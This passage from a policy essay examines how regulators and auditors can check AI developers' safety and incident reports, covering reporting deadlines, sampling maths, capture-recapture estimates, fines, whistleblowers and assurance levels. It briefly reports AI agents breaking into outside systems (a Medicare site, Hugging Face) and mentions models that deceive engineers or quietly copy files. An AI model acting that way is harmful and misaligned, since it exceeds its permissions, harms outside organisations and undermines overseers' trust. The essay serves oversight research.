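The third row was a real possibility. New York's governor issued a memo when she signed the original bill in December 2025, describing the changes she had agreed with the legislature. The passage in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions only the determination. Under that wording, D could have postponed its deadline by postponing the committee meeting.

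California's Act doesn't define "discovering", so D could argue for the latest of the three dates. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the deadline in an analysis as 15 days from the incident itself. That would be stricter but unworkable, since a company that took two months to notice an incident would miss the deadline before it knew about the incident. The enacted version, which counts from discovery, is fairer, but a company can avoid triggering the deadline by not looking for incidents.

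All of these reporting deadlines also depend on how the company classifies the event. An agent that breaks into an outside system has not necessarily caused a critical safety incident, because the definitions mostly require death, injury or harm on a very large scale. If someone at D decides that the event doesn't meet the definition, no deadline starts and the regulator doesn't hear about it.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff first assess whether an event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams then investigate its cause and impact. The company also analyses whether any law requires it to report the event. OpenAI promises to meet the legal deadlines, and the steps may overlap in practice. But if staff took them in order, 72 hours could easily pass before anyone checked whether the event was reportable.

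Companies have to make this first decision because a regulator could not sort through every alert, but the regulator can require them to keep a record of it. The National Law Review advises developers under New York's law to note when the relevant facts became known, who assessed the event and when they decided whether to report it. D should keep these notes for the events it rejected too, with a sentence on which part of the definition each one failed to meet. Its nil statement could then read "we assessed 140 events and classified none as a critical safety incident". An auditor can pick some of the 140 and check whether she agrees with D's classification.

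D should also have someone outside the affected team make the decision, because an engineer who designed a test is a poor judge of whether it went badly wrong.

### Reporting in stages

Explaining an incident usually takes longer than 72 hours, although that is enough time to warn a regulator. Services Australia needed five days from receiving OpenAI's email just to confirm that the weakness existed, even though OpenAI had described it.

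If the law demanded a full attestation in that time, D and its signer would have three bad options. The signer could vouch for an account that nobody had finished checking. She could add "to the best of my knowledge" to every sentence, which would make the attestation true but nearly useless to the regulator. Or D could put off classifying the event so that the reporting period started later. The last option is the worst for the public because it would delay the first warning.

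It makes more sense to ask for three documents, each with a statement that the signer can honestly make when it is due:

| Document | When | What it contains | What the signer vouches for |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | Within 72 hours | What D has confirmed, what it suspects and what it doesn't know | That this is what her team knew at a stated time |
| Amendments | Every two weeks, and at once if an error could put someone at risk | Each change, its date and the earlier statement it replaces | The changes |
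| Final report | Within 60 days of the first notice | The cause, the harm, whom D told and what it has fixed | That the whole report is true and complete |

In a first notice of the Medicare breach, OpenAI could have said that a model had entered the site on 19 June, and that OpenAI had seen no sign that the model reached patients' records but did not yet know whether it had taken any credentials. Services Australia could have changed its passwords that day as a precaution.

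According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York already lets a developer describe the limits of what it knows in an incident report when an unrelated company has modified its model. There is no good reason to limit this to modified models, since a developer may know just as little about an incident with its own unmodified model.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the 60 days for the final report start only when the developer has resolved the incident, and the developer has a lot of influence over when that happens. Counting the 60 days from the first notice instead would remove the incentive to leave an incident open. If the developer still can't explain the cause after 60 days, it should file what it has, list the open questions and attest to that.

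An auditor can also compare a company's amendments with its first notice. If D reported one affected outside organisation in its first notice and five in its third amendment, she can ask when D learned about the other four. A correction alone should never count against a company, because that would give D a reason to say as little as possible at first.

### Looking for evidence against a "none"

To test a claim that no incident occurred, an auditor looks for signs of one in records that staff created for other purposes. An engineer who finds a model somewhere it shouldn't be will probably open a security ticket, even if she doesn't consider it a reportable incident. She may also stop the run, replace a stolen key or write to a colleague. The legal department may hire an outside investigator, whose invoice the auditor can find in the accounts.

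The auditor has to choose which tickets to read. Suppose D's staff opened 4,000 security tickets in the quarter, and five of them concern an incident that D should have reported. If she reads 100 at random, she has only about a 12 percent chance of seeing any of the five. But if she first picks out the 200 tickets that mention an outside system, and all five are among them, reading 100 of those gives her a 97 percent chance. She should still read a few of the others, because an engineer who wanted to hide an incident would avoid mentioning an outside system.

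Some incidents never produce a ticket because nobody at the company notices them, but the organisations they affect might. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. D's auditor should therefore read messages from outside the company, including complaints to customer support, emails to the address for reporting abuse, letters from lawyers and messages from cloud suppliers.

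An auditor can't rely on victims to notice an incident. Nothing in the Medicare timeline suggests that Services Australia had spotted the intrusion before OpenAI wrote to it, so its silence over the summer would not have been evidence that OpenAI's models had caused no incidents.

All three states let members of the public report a critical safety incident through the same channel as developers. The receiving office must review developers' reports, but it "may" review those from the public. For finding omissions, this priority should be reversed, because a report from an outsider is more likely to reveal something the developer left out. An office worried about frivolous reports could still compare every public report with the developers' filings and investigate those that match none of them.

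A "none" is much stronger evidence if D searched the logs of all its test runs for connections to outside systems than if it only asked its managers. D may also have to correct the statement later. If a search in August finds an incident from June, D reports the incident in the third quarter, when it was discovered, and adds a dated note to the "none" it filed for the second. The note shows the regulator that D's searches in June weren't good enough, but not that the person who signed "none" lied.

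Published totals have the same weakness as individual claims of no incident. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature its first yearly report on critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027. The report only has to include anonymised, aggregated information about incidents the office has reviewed. If the total is zero, legislators won't know whether developers had no incidents, missed them or classified them as something else. The office could make the total more useful by also reporting how many events developers assessed and decided were not critical safety incidents, if it can persuade them to share that number.

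### Employees as a source of evidence

An employee may be the only person outside D's management who knows that D left an incident out of its report. An employee's report led the monitor of the mortgage company Ocwen to have its loan reviews retested.

California protects some of these employees from retaliation. According to the Legislature's summary, the law covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

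Someone who knows that D failed to report a critical safety incident should qualify under the second condition. Qualifying is harder for someone who knows about an event that falls just short of the definition, or who isn't sure how a lawyer would classify it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm above a high threshold, and that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation. An evaluator who says that D left an incident out of its report risks losing a client.

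The Illinois bill defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This may leave out the people most likely to discover an incident by chance, such as an engineer who maintains the servers.

California's summary also doesn't list the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, among the places where an employee can safely report a concern. The state's older whistleblower law may protect employees who report to that office, but they shouldn't need legal advice to know whether it does.

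An auditor can make it easier for staff to disclose incidents. She can interview them without their managers present, choose whom to interview herself and ask everyone the same question, such as "Did anything happen this quarter that you expected to see in this report?" If she asks 30 people, nobody stands out for having answered. She can also ask how many messages came through the anonymous channel and what the developer did about each.

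An employee's tip doesn't prove that an incident happened, because the employee may have misunderstood an authorised test or have a grudge. The auditor should use the tip to find a ticket, log or email that shows what happened. The auditor's report can then cite that document instead of the employee, which also protects them.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Some incidents may still appear in no record the auditor has seen. She can estimate how many by comparing two incomplete lists. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and check how many are marked.

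Suppose D's internal log contains 12 incidents over a year, and outside sources, such as affected companies and journalists, know of nine. Six incidents are on both lists, so D and the outside sources together know of 12 + 9 − 6 = 15.

D's log contains six of the nine incidents that outsiders found, or two thirds. If it also contains two thirds of all the incidents there were, its 12 entries are two thirds of the total, and the total is 18. As a formula:

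N ≈ (A × B) / M

The estimated total number of incidents is N = A × B / M, where A is the number on the first list, B the number on the second and M the number on both. Here N is 12 × 9 / 6 = 18. The two lists contain 15 different incidents, so about three are on neither list.

With lists this short, the estimate is rough. The formula would give about 15 if one more of the outsiders' nine incidents had been in D's log, and about 22 if one fewer had been. The auditor also has to match the lists correctly. If she doesn't recognise that "unusual traffic on 4 May" in D's log and "break-in at a hospital" in a newspaper are the same incident, she will count too few shared incidents and her estimate will be too high.

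The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that outsiders are as likely to notice an incident in D's log as any other incident. This is rarely quite true. If a model crashes a company's website, both D and the company will probably notice, but both may miss a model that quietly copies a file. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low.

The error can be big. Suppose D really had 48 incidents, eight conspicuous and 40 subtle. D logged all eight conspicuous ones and four subtle ones. Outsiders noticed six of the conspicuous ones and three subtle ones that D had not logged. The lists again contain 12 and nine incidents, with six on both, so the formula still gives 18, which is 30 too few.

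The lists can also influence each other. If D logs an incident only after reading about it in the news, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. Whistleblowers tend to report what the log leaves out, so adding their tips to the outside list makes the estimate too high. The auditor should investigate those tips separately.

The method also can't count incidents that one side had no chance of seeing. If a model deceives D's engineers but affects nothing outside the company, there is no affected outsider to report it. The auditor should leave such incidents out of both lists and say that the estimate doesn't cover them.

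The figure of 18 is best read as a rough minimum, because the most likely error is that both sides miss the subtle incidents. It would be enough to make an auditor doubt a report of 12 and to justify asking D for a wider search. It is not evidence that D broke a rule, since nobody can say what the three missing incidents were or whether they were reportable.

A drill avoids some of these problems. The auditor stages 20 harmless incidents without warning most of D's staff. For example, a test agent might try to reach a server that is off limits to it but belongs to the auditor. If 14 of the staged incidents end up in D's log, the log catches about 70 percent of incidents like these, and 12 real entries suggest about 17 real incidents. The auditor knows how many incidents she staged, so she doesn't need a second list. However, the estimate depends on how closely the staged incidents resemble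 real ones, and an incident that an auditor can think of is probably easier to notice than one that nobody expected.

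## How much to check and what a false report should cost

An auditor can't rerun all of Developer D's safety tests or read all 4,000 of its security tickets. She has to check a sample, and she needs to know how likely it is to miss something. If D's managers are thinking of lying, they will want to know that too, and what happens if she catches them.

### How many records to check

Suppose D has tens of thousands of records of computing jobs, and 5 percent of them are wrong. Each record the auditor picks at random has a 95 percent chance of being right, and the chance that all of them are right shrinks with every record she adds. If p is the share of wrong records and n is the number she checks:

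chance of finding at least one wrong record = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 5 percent, 59 checks give her a 95 percent chance. The total hardly matters as long as it is large, so 59 checks work about as well for 2 million records as for 20,000. Rare errors need many more:

| Share of records that are wrong | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
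| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A quick approximation is to divide three by the error rate.

An auditor who checks 59 records will probably find an error if 5 percent or more of the records are wrong. If she finds none, some records may still be wrong. She would almost certainly miss a single bad record among 20,000, which matters if that record is the only trace of a stolen model.

Short lists work differently because each check leaves noticeably fewer records unchecked. Suppose four of D's 40 test records are wrong and she checks ten. The chance that all four are among the 30 she leaves out is 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37, or about 30 percent, so she finds at least one about 70 percent of the time. If she checks 20, that rises to about 95 percent. But if only one record is wrong, checking 20 gives her a 50 percent chance of finding it, and she needs to check 38 to reach 95 percent. With a list of 40,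 she might as well match every test to its log and use sampling only for expensive work such as reruns.

All these figures assume that she recognises every wrong record she checks. If she spots only half of them, she needs 119 checks in the first example instead of 59.

If D's staff don't produce a record she has picked, and she can't test the item in some other suitable way, GAO's audit manual requires her to count it as an error. This is a good rule for AI audits too, since otherwise D could improve its results by losing files. The manual also requires auditors to assume that an error is typical of the records they didn't check, unless they have highly persuasive evidence that it isn't and the audit director agrees. This strict standard is useful here because D's engineers will nearly always believe that their mistake was a one-off.

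Giving every record an equal chance of being picked is a poor way to check computing power, because a few huge jobs use most of it. Financial auditors have the same problem with large invoices, so they often pick random dollars instead of random invoices, which makes a $1,000 invoice ten times as likely to come up as a $100 one. D's auditor could pick random chip-hours in the same way. If one job among 10,000 used a quarter of all the chip-hours, ten random jobs would have a 0.1 percent chance of including it, while ten random chip-hours would have a 94 percent chance. She has to draw the chip-hours from the scheduler's log, not from D's report.

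### Why every developer needs an audit

A tax office audits a sample of taxpayers because it has millions of them, but an AI regulator has perhaps a dozen large developers to oversee. If it audits three of 12 each year, a company that lies has a 75 percent chance of not being audited that year. The regulator also learns little about the other nine companies from three clean audits, because their staff, software and practices are different.

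It makes more sense to audit every company and sample its records than to audit only a sample of companies. The yearly outside audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* will do roughly this from 2028. Good auditors may be scarce at first, in which case a regulator could ask for a short audit of every company and a long one of a few chosen at random. If the number of developers grows to a hundred or so, sampling companies will become more reasonable, with those that report just under a threshold more likely to be selected.

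### When a false report pays

Let G be what D gains from a false report, a the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit detects the falsehood, and F the penalty. Lying doesn't pay if:

a × d × F > G

Suppose D can earn an extra $10 million by hiding a failed test and releasing its model a week early. An auditor comes every year, so a is 1, and she has a 50% chance of finding the hidden test. With a fine of $1 million, the expected cost of lying is $500,000, a twentieth of the gain. The fine would have to exceed $20 million for the expected cost to outweigh the gain. If the regulator audited D in only one year out of four, chosen at random, the fine would have to exceed $80 million.

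Auditors also make mistakes, and the risk of a wrongful fine makes honesty less attractive. If f is the chance that an audit finds fault with a truthful report, D saves only the difference by telling the truth, and the condition becomes:

a × (d − f) × F > G

With f at 10 percent, the $20 million in the example becomes $25 million.

The formula is crude. D's managers may fear scandal, angry customers or prison more than a fine, and a manager whose company is behind a rival may value an early release at far more than a week's revenue. The company may also not pay the fine until years later, after the people who lied have left. And the formula is of little use against carelessness, since someone who doesn't know a report is wrong isn't weighing the chance of being caught.

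I would increase the chance of detection rather than the fine. Doubling either has the same effect in theory, but better audits also find honest mistakes, and a court may be reluctant to impose an enormous fine.

### Keeping D guessing

So far the chance of an audit has been a fixed number, but the regulator chooses it and D can react. Mathematicians have studied this problem, called an inspection game, since the 1960s, when Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation and later Michael Maschler modelled the policing of arms-control treaties.

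If the regulator always audits, D reports honestly, and the audits find nothing and start to look like a waste of money. If the regulator then stops, D can lie. Neither side has a fixed choice that it would want to keep once the other knew about it, so in the game's solution both sides act at random. The regulator audits just often enough that D gains nothing on average by lying:

a = G / (d × F)

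With a gain of $10 million, a detection rate of one half and a fine of $40 million, the regulator audits every other year on average. D lies just often enough for an audit to repay its cost. If an audit costs $2 million and catching a lie is worth $40 million to the public, D lies 10 percent of the time, since 10 percent × 0.5 × $40 million is $2 million.

If legislators double the fine to $80 million, the regulator can save money by auditing half as often. But D still lies 10 percent of the time, because that rate depends only on what an audit costs and achieves.

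The regulator can avoid this by announcing an audit rate slightly above the one in the formula and keeping to it even when audits find nothing. D then does better by being honest. But D has to believe the announcement, and it has more reason to do so if the law requires the audits, as in Illinois, than if they depend on a budget that officials can cut every year.

An audit loses much of its effect if the developer can predict when it will happen. If the auditor always arrives in the last week of the quarter, D only needs to keep its logs in order for one week in 13. One surprise visit a year is better, but D can relax for the rest of the year once it is over. The regulator could instead draw lots every month, with a one in four chance of a visit. D would get three visits a year on average, and its managers couldn't use a visit in March to predict whether there would be another in April.

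The same applies to records. D will know that its yearly audit is coming, but it shouldn't know which records the auditor will want. D should hand over its full numbered list of tests before the auditor draws her sample, which she should do using public random numbers such as those from the NIST beacon. That way, D can't tidy up the chosen records beforehand, and anyone can later confirm that she didn't pick easy ones as a favour.

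### Roads, tax returns and town halls

Economists have tested whether people behave more honestly when an audit is more likely. One of the best-known experiments took place in 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes. The villages were building roads with public money, and *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) compared each road's official cost with an independent estimate by engineers, treating the difference as missing money.

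Government auditors normally checked 4 percent of such projects, but in some randomly chosen villages they checked every one. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* reports that missing spending fell from 27.7 to 19.2 percentage points. The drop was substantial, but a lot of money still went missing in villages where an audit was certain. In the formula, a had risen to 1, but d and F could still be low.

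Olken also tried getting more villagers to monitor the projects, which had little effect on average. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a draft paper that builds on his experiment, found that the extra monitoring greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but that the effect disappeared in audited villages. If AI companies are similar, D's employees may speak up less once they assume that an auditor will find the problem anyway, so she should ask them.

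The most useful evidence for AI comes from Denmark. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

Employers and banks report most Danish income directly to the tax authority. The working paper *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* put evasion at 0.3 percent for income reported by third parties and 37 percent for self-reported income. Self-reported income was about 5 percent of the total but accounted for nearly nine tenths of the evasion.

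The NBER paper *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* concludes that low tax evasion in rich countries has more to do with the difficulty of cheating than with moral reluctance. Kleven and colleagues found that people declared more self-reported income after an audit or a threatening letter, especially if the letter gave a higher chance of an audit.

Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries since 2003 to decide which municipalities to audit for their use of federal money. By 2015 it had carried out more than 2,000 audits. Some municipalities had been drawn more than once, so *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) could compare those that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made legal action 20 percent more likely. Corruption seems to have fallen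 mainly because politicians feared consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

None of these percentages applies to AI developers. Unlike village heads and taxpayers, AI developers have legal departments. Auditors also can't measure catastrophic risk directly, the way an engineer can dig up a road to see how much gravel is in it. The percentages are also averages over hundreds or thousands of cases. For a regulator that oversees 12 companies, an 8 percent improvement is little reassurance if one of them is hiding a serious incident.

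The Danish difference between 0.3 and 37 percent is so large that its lesson probably does apply to AI developers. Almost everything in D's report is self-reported. The regulator could instead get computing power figures directly from cloud companies and chip suppliers, as Denmark gets wage figures from employers, and test results directly from outside evaluators. Incidents inside D would remain self-reported, so auditors should spend a larger share of their time on them.

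A dozen companies are too few to repeat these experiments on, because one dishonest company could decide the result. But a regulator could randomise within a company. The auditor could tell a randomly chosen half of D's testing teams that she will rerun some of their results, then check both halves equally and compare their errors.

### What the state laws charge

In all three states, a large developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report a critical incident, or breaking its own safety framework. The table's California entries come from the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and its New York entries come from the New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026) and the neighbouring section on large frontier developer disclosure.

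| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Most for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Who can seek these fines | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| False information in the disclosure statement | No such statement | $1,000 a day until corrected | $1,000 a day until corrected |
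| Skipping the yearly outside audit | No audit required | No audit required | Counts as a violation |

A company with $500 million in annual revenue, roughly the minimum to count as large, takes in about $1.37 million a day. That revenue would cover a $1 million fine in under 18 hours and a $1,000 fine in about a minute. Even if every lie were detected, the maximum fine for a first violation would deter only lies that gain the company less than $1 million.

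Suppose D hid its reinforcement learning to stay under the computing threshold, and so failed to file a framework, a transparency report and four quarterly summaries. If a court treated these as six violations, the maximum total fine would be $6 million in California and $16 million in New York. But the laws don't specify how to count violations, or whether a "subsequent" one has to come after a penalty for the first.

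Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models for offenses that include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. The states would do well to tie their maximum fines to revenue too.

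The state fines also apply only to large frontier developers, even though smaller ones share some of the reporting duties. A company with $400 million in revenue that concealed an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it, but a prosecutor might find another law that applies.

California's good-faith exception, in the text on Public.Law, covers false statements that were honest and reasonable, but not a failure to file. An incomplete report is arguably not a "compliant document", so a developer that left out a required item might be liable even if every sentence was true and the omission was innocent. That reading would let a state punish pure omissions, for which the Macquarie decision barred private lawsuits under one securities rule. An innocent omission should still carry a smaller penalty than a deliberate one, and the laws allow this because the amount depends on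 the severity of the violation.

The New York and Illinois laws don't start until January 2027, so the first test of these penalties will probably come from California. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

### A score of 104 that should have been −142

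The case of MORSECORP, a small defence contractor in Massachusetts, shows how a false self-assessment can be discovered and what it can cost. The company worked for the US Army and Air Force, which required it to follow 110 cybersecurity measures. Contractors score their own compliance from −203 to 110 and enter the result in a government database. In January 2021, MORSECORP gave itself 104.

The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) sets out what happened next:

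| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | MORSECORP hires an outside consultant to check its security |
| 27 July 2022 | The consultant gives it a score of −142, with about 22 percent of the measures in place |
| 19 January 2023 | Kevin Berich files a whistleblower lawsuit |
| 9 March 2023 | The government serves MORSECORP with a subpoena |
| 15 June 2023 | MORSECORP replaces the 104 with a score of 57 |
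| May 2024 | It reaches 110 |

The company left the old score in place for almost 11 months after learning that it was wrong by 246 points. It admitted these facts and agreed to pay $4.6 million.

Berich caught the error, which he was well placed to do as MORSECORP's head of security. The chronology suggests that the database played no part. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), he alleged that he had raised the problems with senior executives, including the chief executive, and that they disregarded him several times before agreeing to hire the consultant. His reward was 18.5 percent of the settlement, or $851,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

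The state AI laws offer no such reward. Even if they did, 18.5 percent of a $1 million fine would be $185,000, which isn't much for someone who may never work in the industry again.

It is hard to say whether $4.6 million was enough. Half of it was restitution. If that half roughly matched what MORSECORP had gained, the company paid twice its gain, and at that rate lying loses money on average only when the chance of getting caught is above one half. Without Berich, that chance was surely much lower. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement* notes that his complaint identified more than $100 million in potentially problematic contracts. Those were allegations, and the military might have awarded some of the contracts anyway, but a 5 percent profit on them would have covered the settlement.

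Some of the legal advice that followed the MORSECORP case should worry regulators. Crowell & Moring suggested that companies consider having outside assessments done under attorney-client privilege, to reduce the risk that the government uses the findings against them. D could do the same with an unwelcome safety review. The firm also pointed out that no rule expressly required MORSECORP to update its score after the consultant's assessment. An AI regulator could address both problems by requiring D to correct its report whenever it learns that a figure is materially wrong, regardless of who found the error or who hired them.

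### What an honest correction should cost

In July 2022, MORSECORP's managers could correct the score and reveal that it had been wrong for 18 months, or keep quiet, knowing the government might never find out. A regulator that wants corrections has to make companies better off correcting a false score than hiding it.

Suppose a developer discovers a mistake in last quarter's report and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that anyone else will find it. If the full fine is $1 million, the expected fine for staying silent is $200,000. Managers who care only about money will report the mistake only if the fine for a self-reported error is lower than that, so a discount of a third or a half would not be enough.

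But if corrections are almost free, D has less reason to get the report right the first time. Suppose careful checking before each filing would cost $200,000 and cut the chance of a serious error from 30 percent to 5 percent. The checking is worth the money to D only if a serious error costs it more than $800,000, even when D corrects the error itself.

No single fine for a corrected error can get D both to disclose mistakes and to prevent them, because disclosure requires a fine under $200,000 and prevention requires one over $800,000. A single fine could do both if the full fine were above $4 million, because silence would then cost D more than $800,000. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises wherever the maximum fine is low and errors are hard to find.

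Attaching conditions to reduced fines can encourage some of the checking and reporting that fines alone can't. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's policy on self-reported violations, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though the agency may still recover what the company gained from the violation. A company without systematic checks can get at most 75 percent off the punitive part. One that repeats a similar violation within three years loses the discount.

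An AI regulator could adopt something close to this. A developer would pay little or nothing if it corrected a report within, say, ten business days of discovering the error and showed which check should have caught it. A third correction of the same kind would bring the full fine. The auditor could also check more records the following year, which would take up a careless company's time and money without punishing it for telling the truth.

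First notices of incidents should be exempt, because the developer has only 72 hours to write them and everyone expects them to change. Quarterly reports should not be, since the developer has weeks to check them.

The offer also has to expire. MORSECORP corrected its score three months after the subpoena, and as Bass, Berry & Sims point out, a company can't voluntarily disclose what the government is already investigating. D's chance to come forward should end when the regulator asks about the matter or when the auditor draws her sample, whichever happens first. If D could wait to see which records she picked, it would correct those and leave the rest.

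## Who audits the reports and how much assurance an audit gives

Heavily polluting factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat must have an auditor measure their emissions every year. The auditor visits three times and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Around 2010, plants that hired private auditors paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) a year, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

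Each of these plants chose and paid its own auditor, as Developer D will under Illinois's law if it counts as a large frontier developer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator and covering 473 plants, that tested what happens when a plant can't choose and pay its own auditor.

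Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where a made-up number attracts little attention. Across all pollutants, the audits showed compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the repeat measurements did.

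For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid each one a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the more accurate half of the auditors receiving 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter receiving 35,000.

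False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked both at plants that had hired them and at plants that hadn't, and they reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't, so better auditors don't explain the drop. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, cut their emissions most. The regulator had cut off the power or water of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment, so plants had good reason to care what an auditor wrote.

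Some auditors still misreported after the reform. In the reformed half, 39 percent of their particulate readings fell just under the limit, against 14 percent of the repeat measurements. Because all four changes took effect at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. For instance, if a plant can still choose its auditor, an auditor's reputation for leniency remains valuable no matter how often someone repeats the measurements.

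### Copying Gujarat with a dozen clients

Gujarat had 42 private audit firms in the first year of the experiment. An AI regulator might have three or four firms that can do the work and a dozen developers to audit.

Random assignment would still work, though less well. The regulator could list the firms that have the right skills and no ties to D, then draw one at random. D would know the candidates and could try to please all of them, but it couldn't hire the most lenient. A new auditor every year would spend months learning how D's systems work, so the regulator could assign each firm for three years and bar it from the next draw. Gujarat's ordinary rules already stopped a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but that wasn't enough on its own because the plant still chose the replacement.

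Central payment is the easiest part to copy. D would pay a fee to the regulator, which would pay the auditor a fixed amount regardless of her findings. That amount has to cover the cost of the work. If an audit is priced below the cost of rerunning a few safety tests, the regulator should ask what the auditor left out.

Because there are so few audits, it would be better for repeat checks to cover a fifth of the work in every audit, much as outside accountants retested the mortgage companies' samples.

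Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest measure to transfer to AI. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, and so should two auditors who add up D's chip-hours. But two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether D's safeguards are adequate. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would learn to write the conclusion they expected from the other. A regulator could limit accuracy bonuses to counts and exclude judgements.

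### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish between two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, an auditor collects enough evidence to state an opinion outright, for example that a company's accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. This is the usual standard for a public company's yearly accounts. For limited assurance, she does much less, mostly questioning staff and looking for numbers that seem out of line. She then reports that nothing came to her attention to suggest the accounts are materially wrong. American public companies' quarterly accounts normally get this kind of review.

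Suppose D reports 1.1 × 10^26 training operations. To give limited assurance, the auditor could read D's reconciliation, ask the head of computing about the unexplained row, and compare the total with last year's. To give reasonable assurance, she would also have to trace jobs from the list of chips, examine suppliers' invoices, and redo the calculation.

Readers can easily take too much reassurance from a limited assurance conclusion, because an auditor who looked at very little can truthfully write "nothing came to our attention." Reasonable assurance isn't certainty either, since forged records or several managers telling the same lie can fool a careful auditor.

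### Four levels of access to an AI company

Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to AI developers with four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which they call limited, moderate, high and very high. Each level gives the auditor more to look at and leaves less for her to take on trust. The readiness dates are their estimates from January 2026, and they describe the costs as loose guesses:

| Level | What the auditor sees | What she takes on trust | When it might be ready | Cost |
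|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what D tells her, including how it trained the model | Already in use | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, months at least | Also samples of training and test logs, computing records, past incidents, and staff from across the company | That the samples are typical and D isn't actively deceiving her | Early to mid-2026 | About $1 million or more |
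| AAL-3, several years | The weights of every model, full computing accounts, internal safety messages, and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, continuous | Also tamper-evident logs on all the computers, surprise inspections, and sample chips to take apart | That D has no method of evasion unknown to the experts | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

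D's first draft left out 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning and nine of its 40 planned safety tests. An auditor at AAL-1 would probably miss both omissions. She would run her own tests on the model and might find a dangerous ability, but she would rely on what D told her about the training. METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models, which list unverified assurances, seem closest to this level.

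An auditor at AAL-2 has a good chance of finding the nine tests, because she reads test logs and repeats some of D's evaluations. She finds the missing training only if it appears in the computing records she samples, and D could keep a whole cluster of computers out of those records. An auditor at AAL-3 accounts for all of D's computing power, so she should find a training run of that size unless D has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

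Only AAL-4 deals with tampering. At every lower level, the evidence passes through something D could corrupt, such as a document, a database or a monitoring program on D's own machines. At AAL-4, separate teams test the monitoring by trying to defeat it, making unannounced visits and destroying a few chips to look for hidden changes. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms-control treaty, in which each side assumes the other will cheat if it can.

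The paper concedes that an entirely new trick could get past auditors at AAL-4, so its summary goes a little too far in describing them as able to rule out materially significant deception. According to the paper, AAL-4 is infeasible today and AAL-3 is very difficult at best, and its dates for both depend on heavy investment starting soon. For now, it recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

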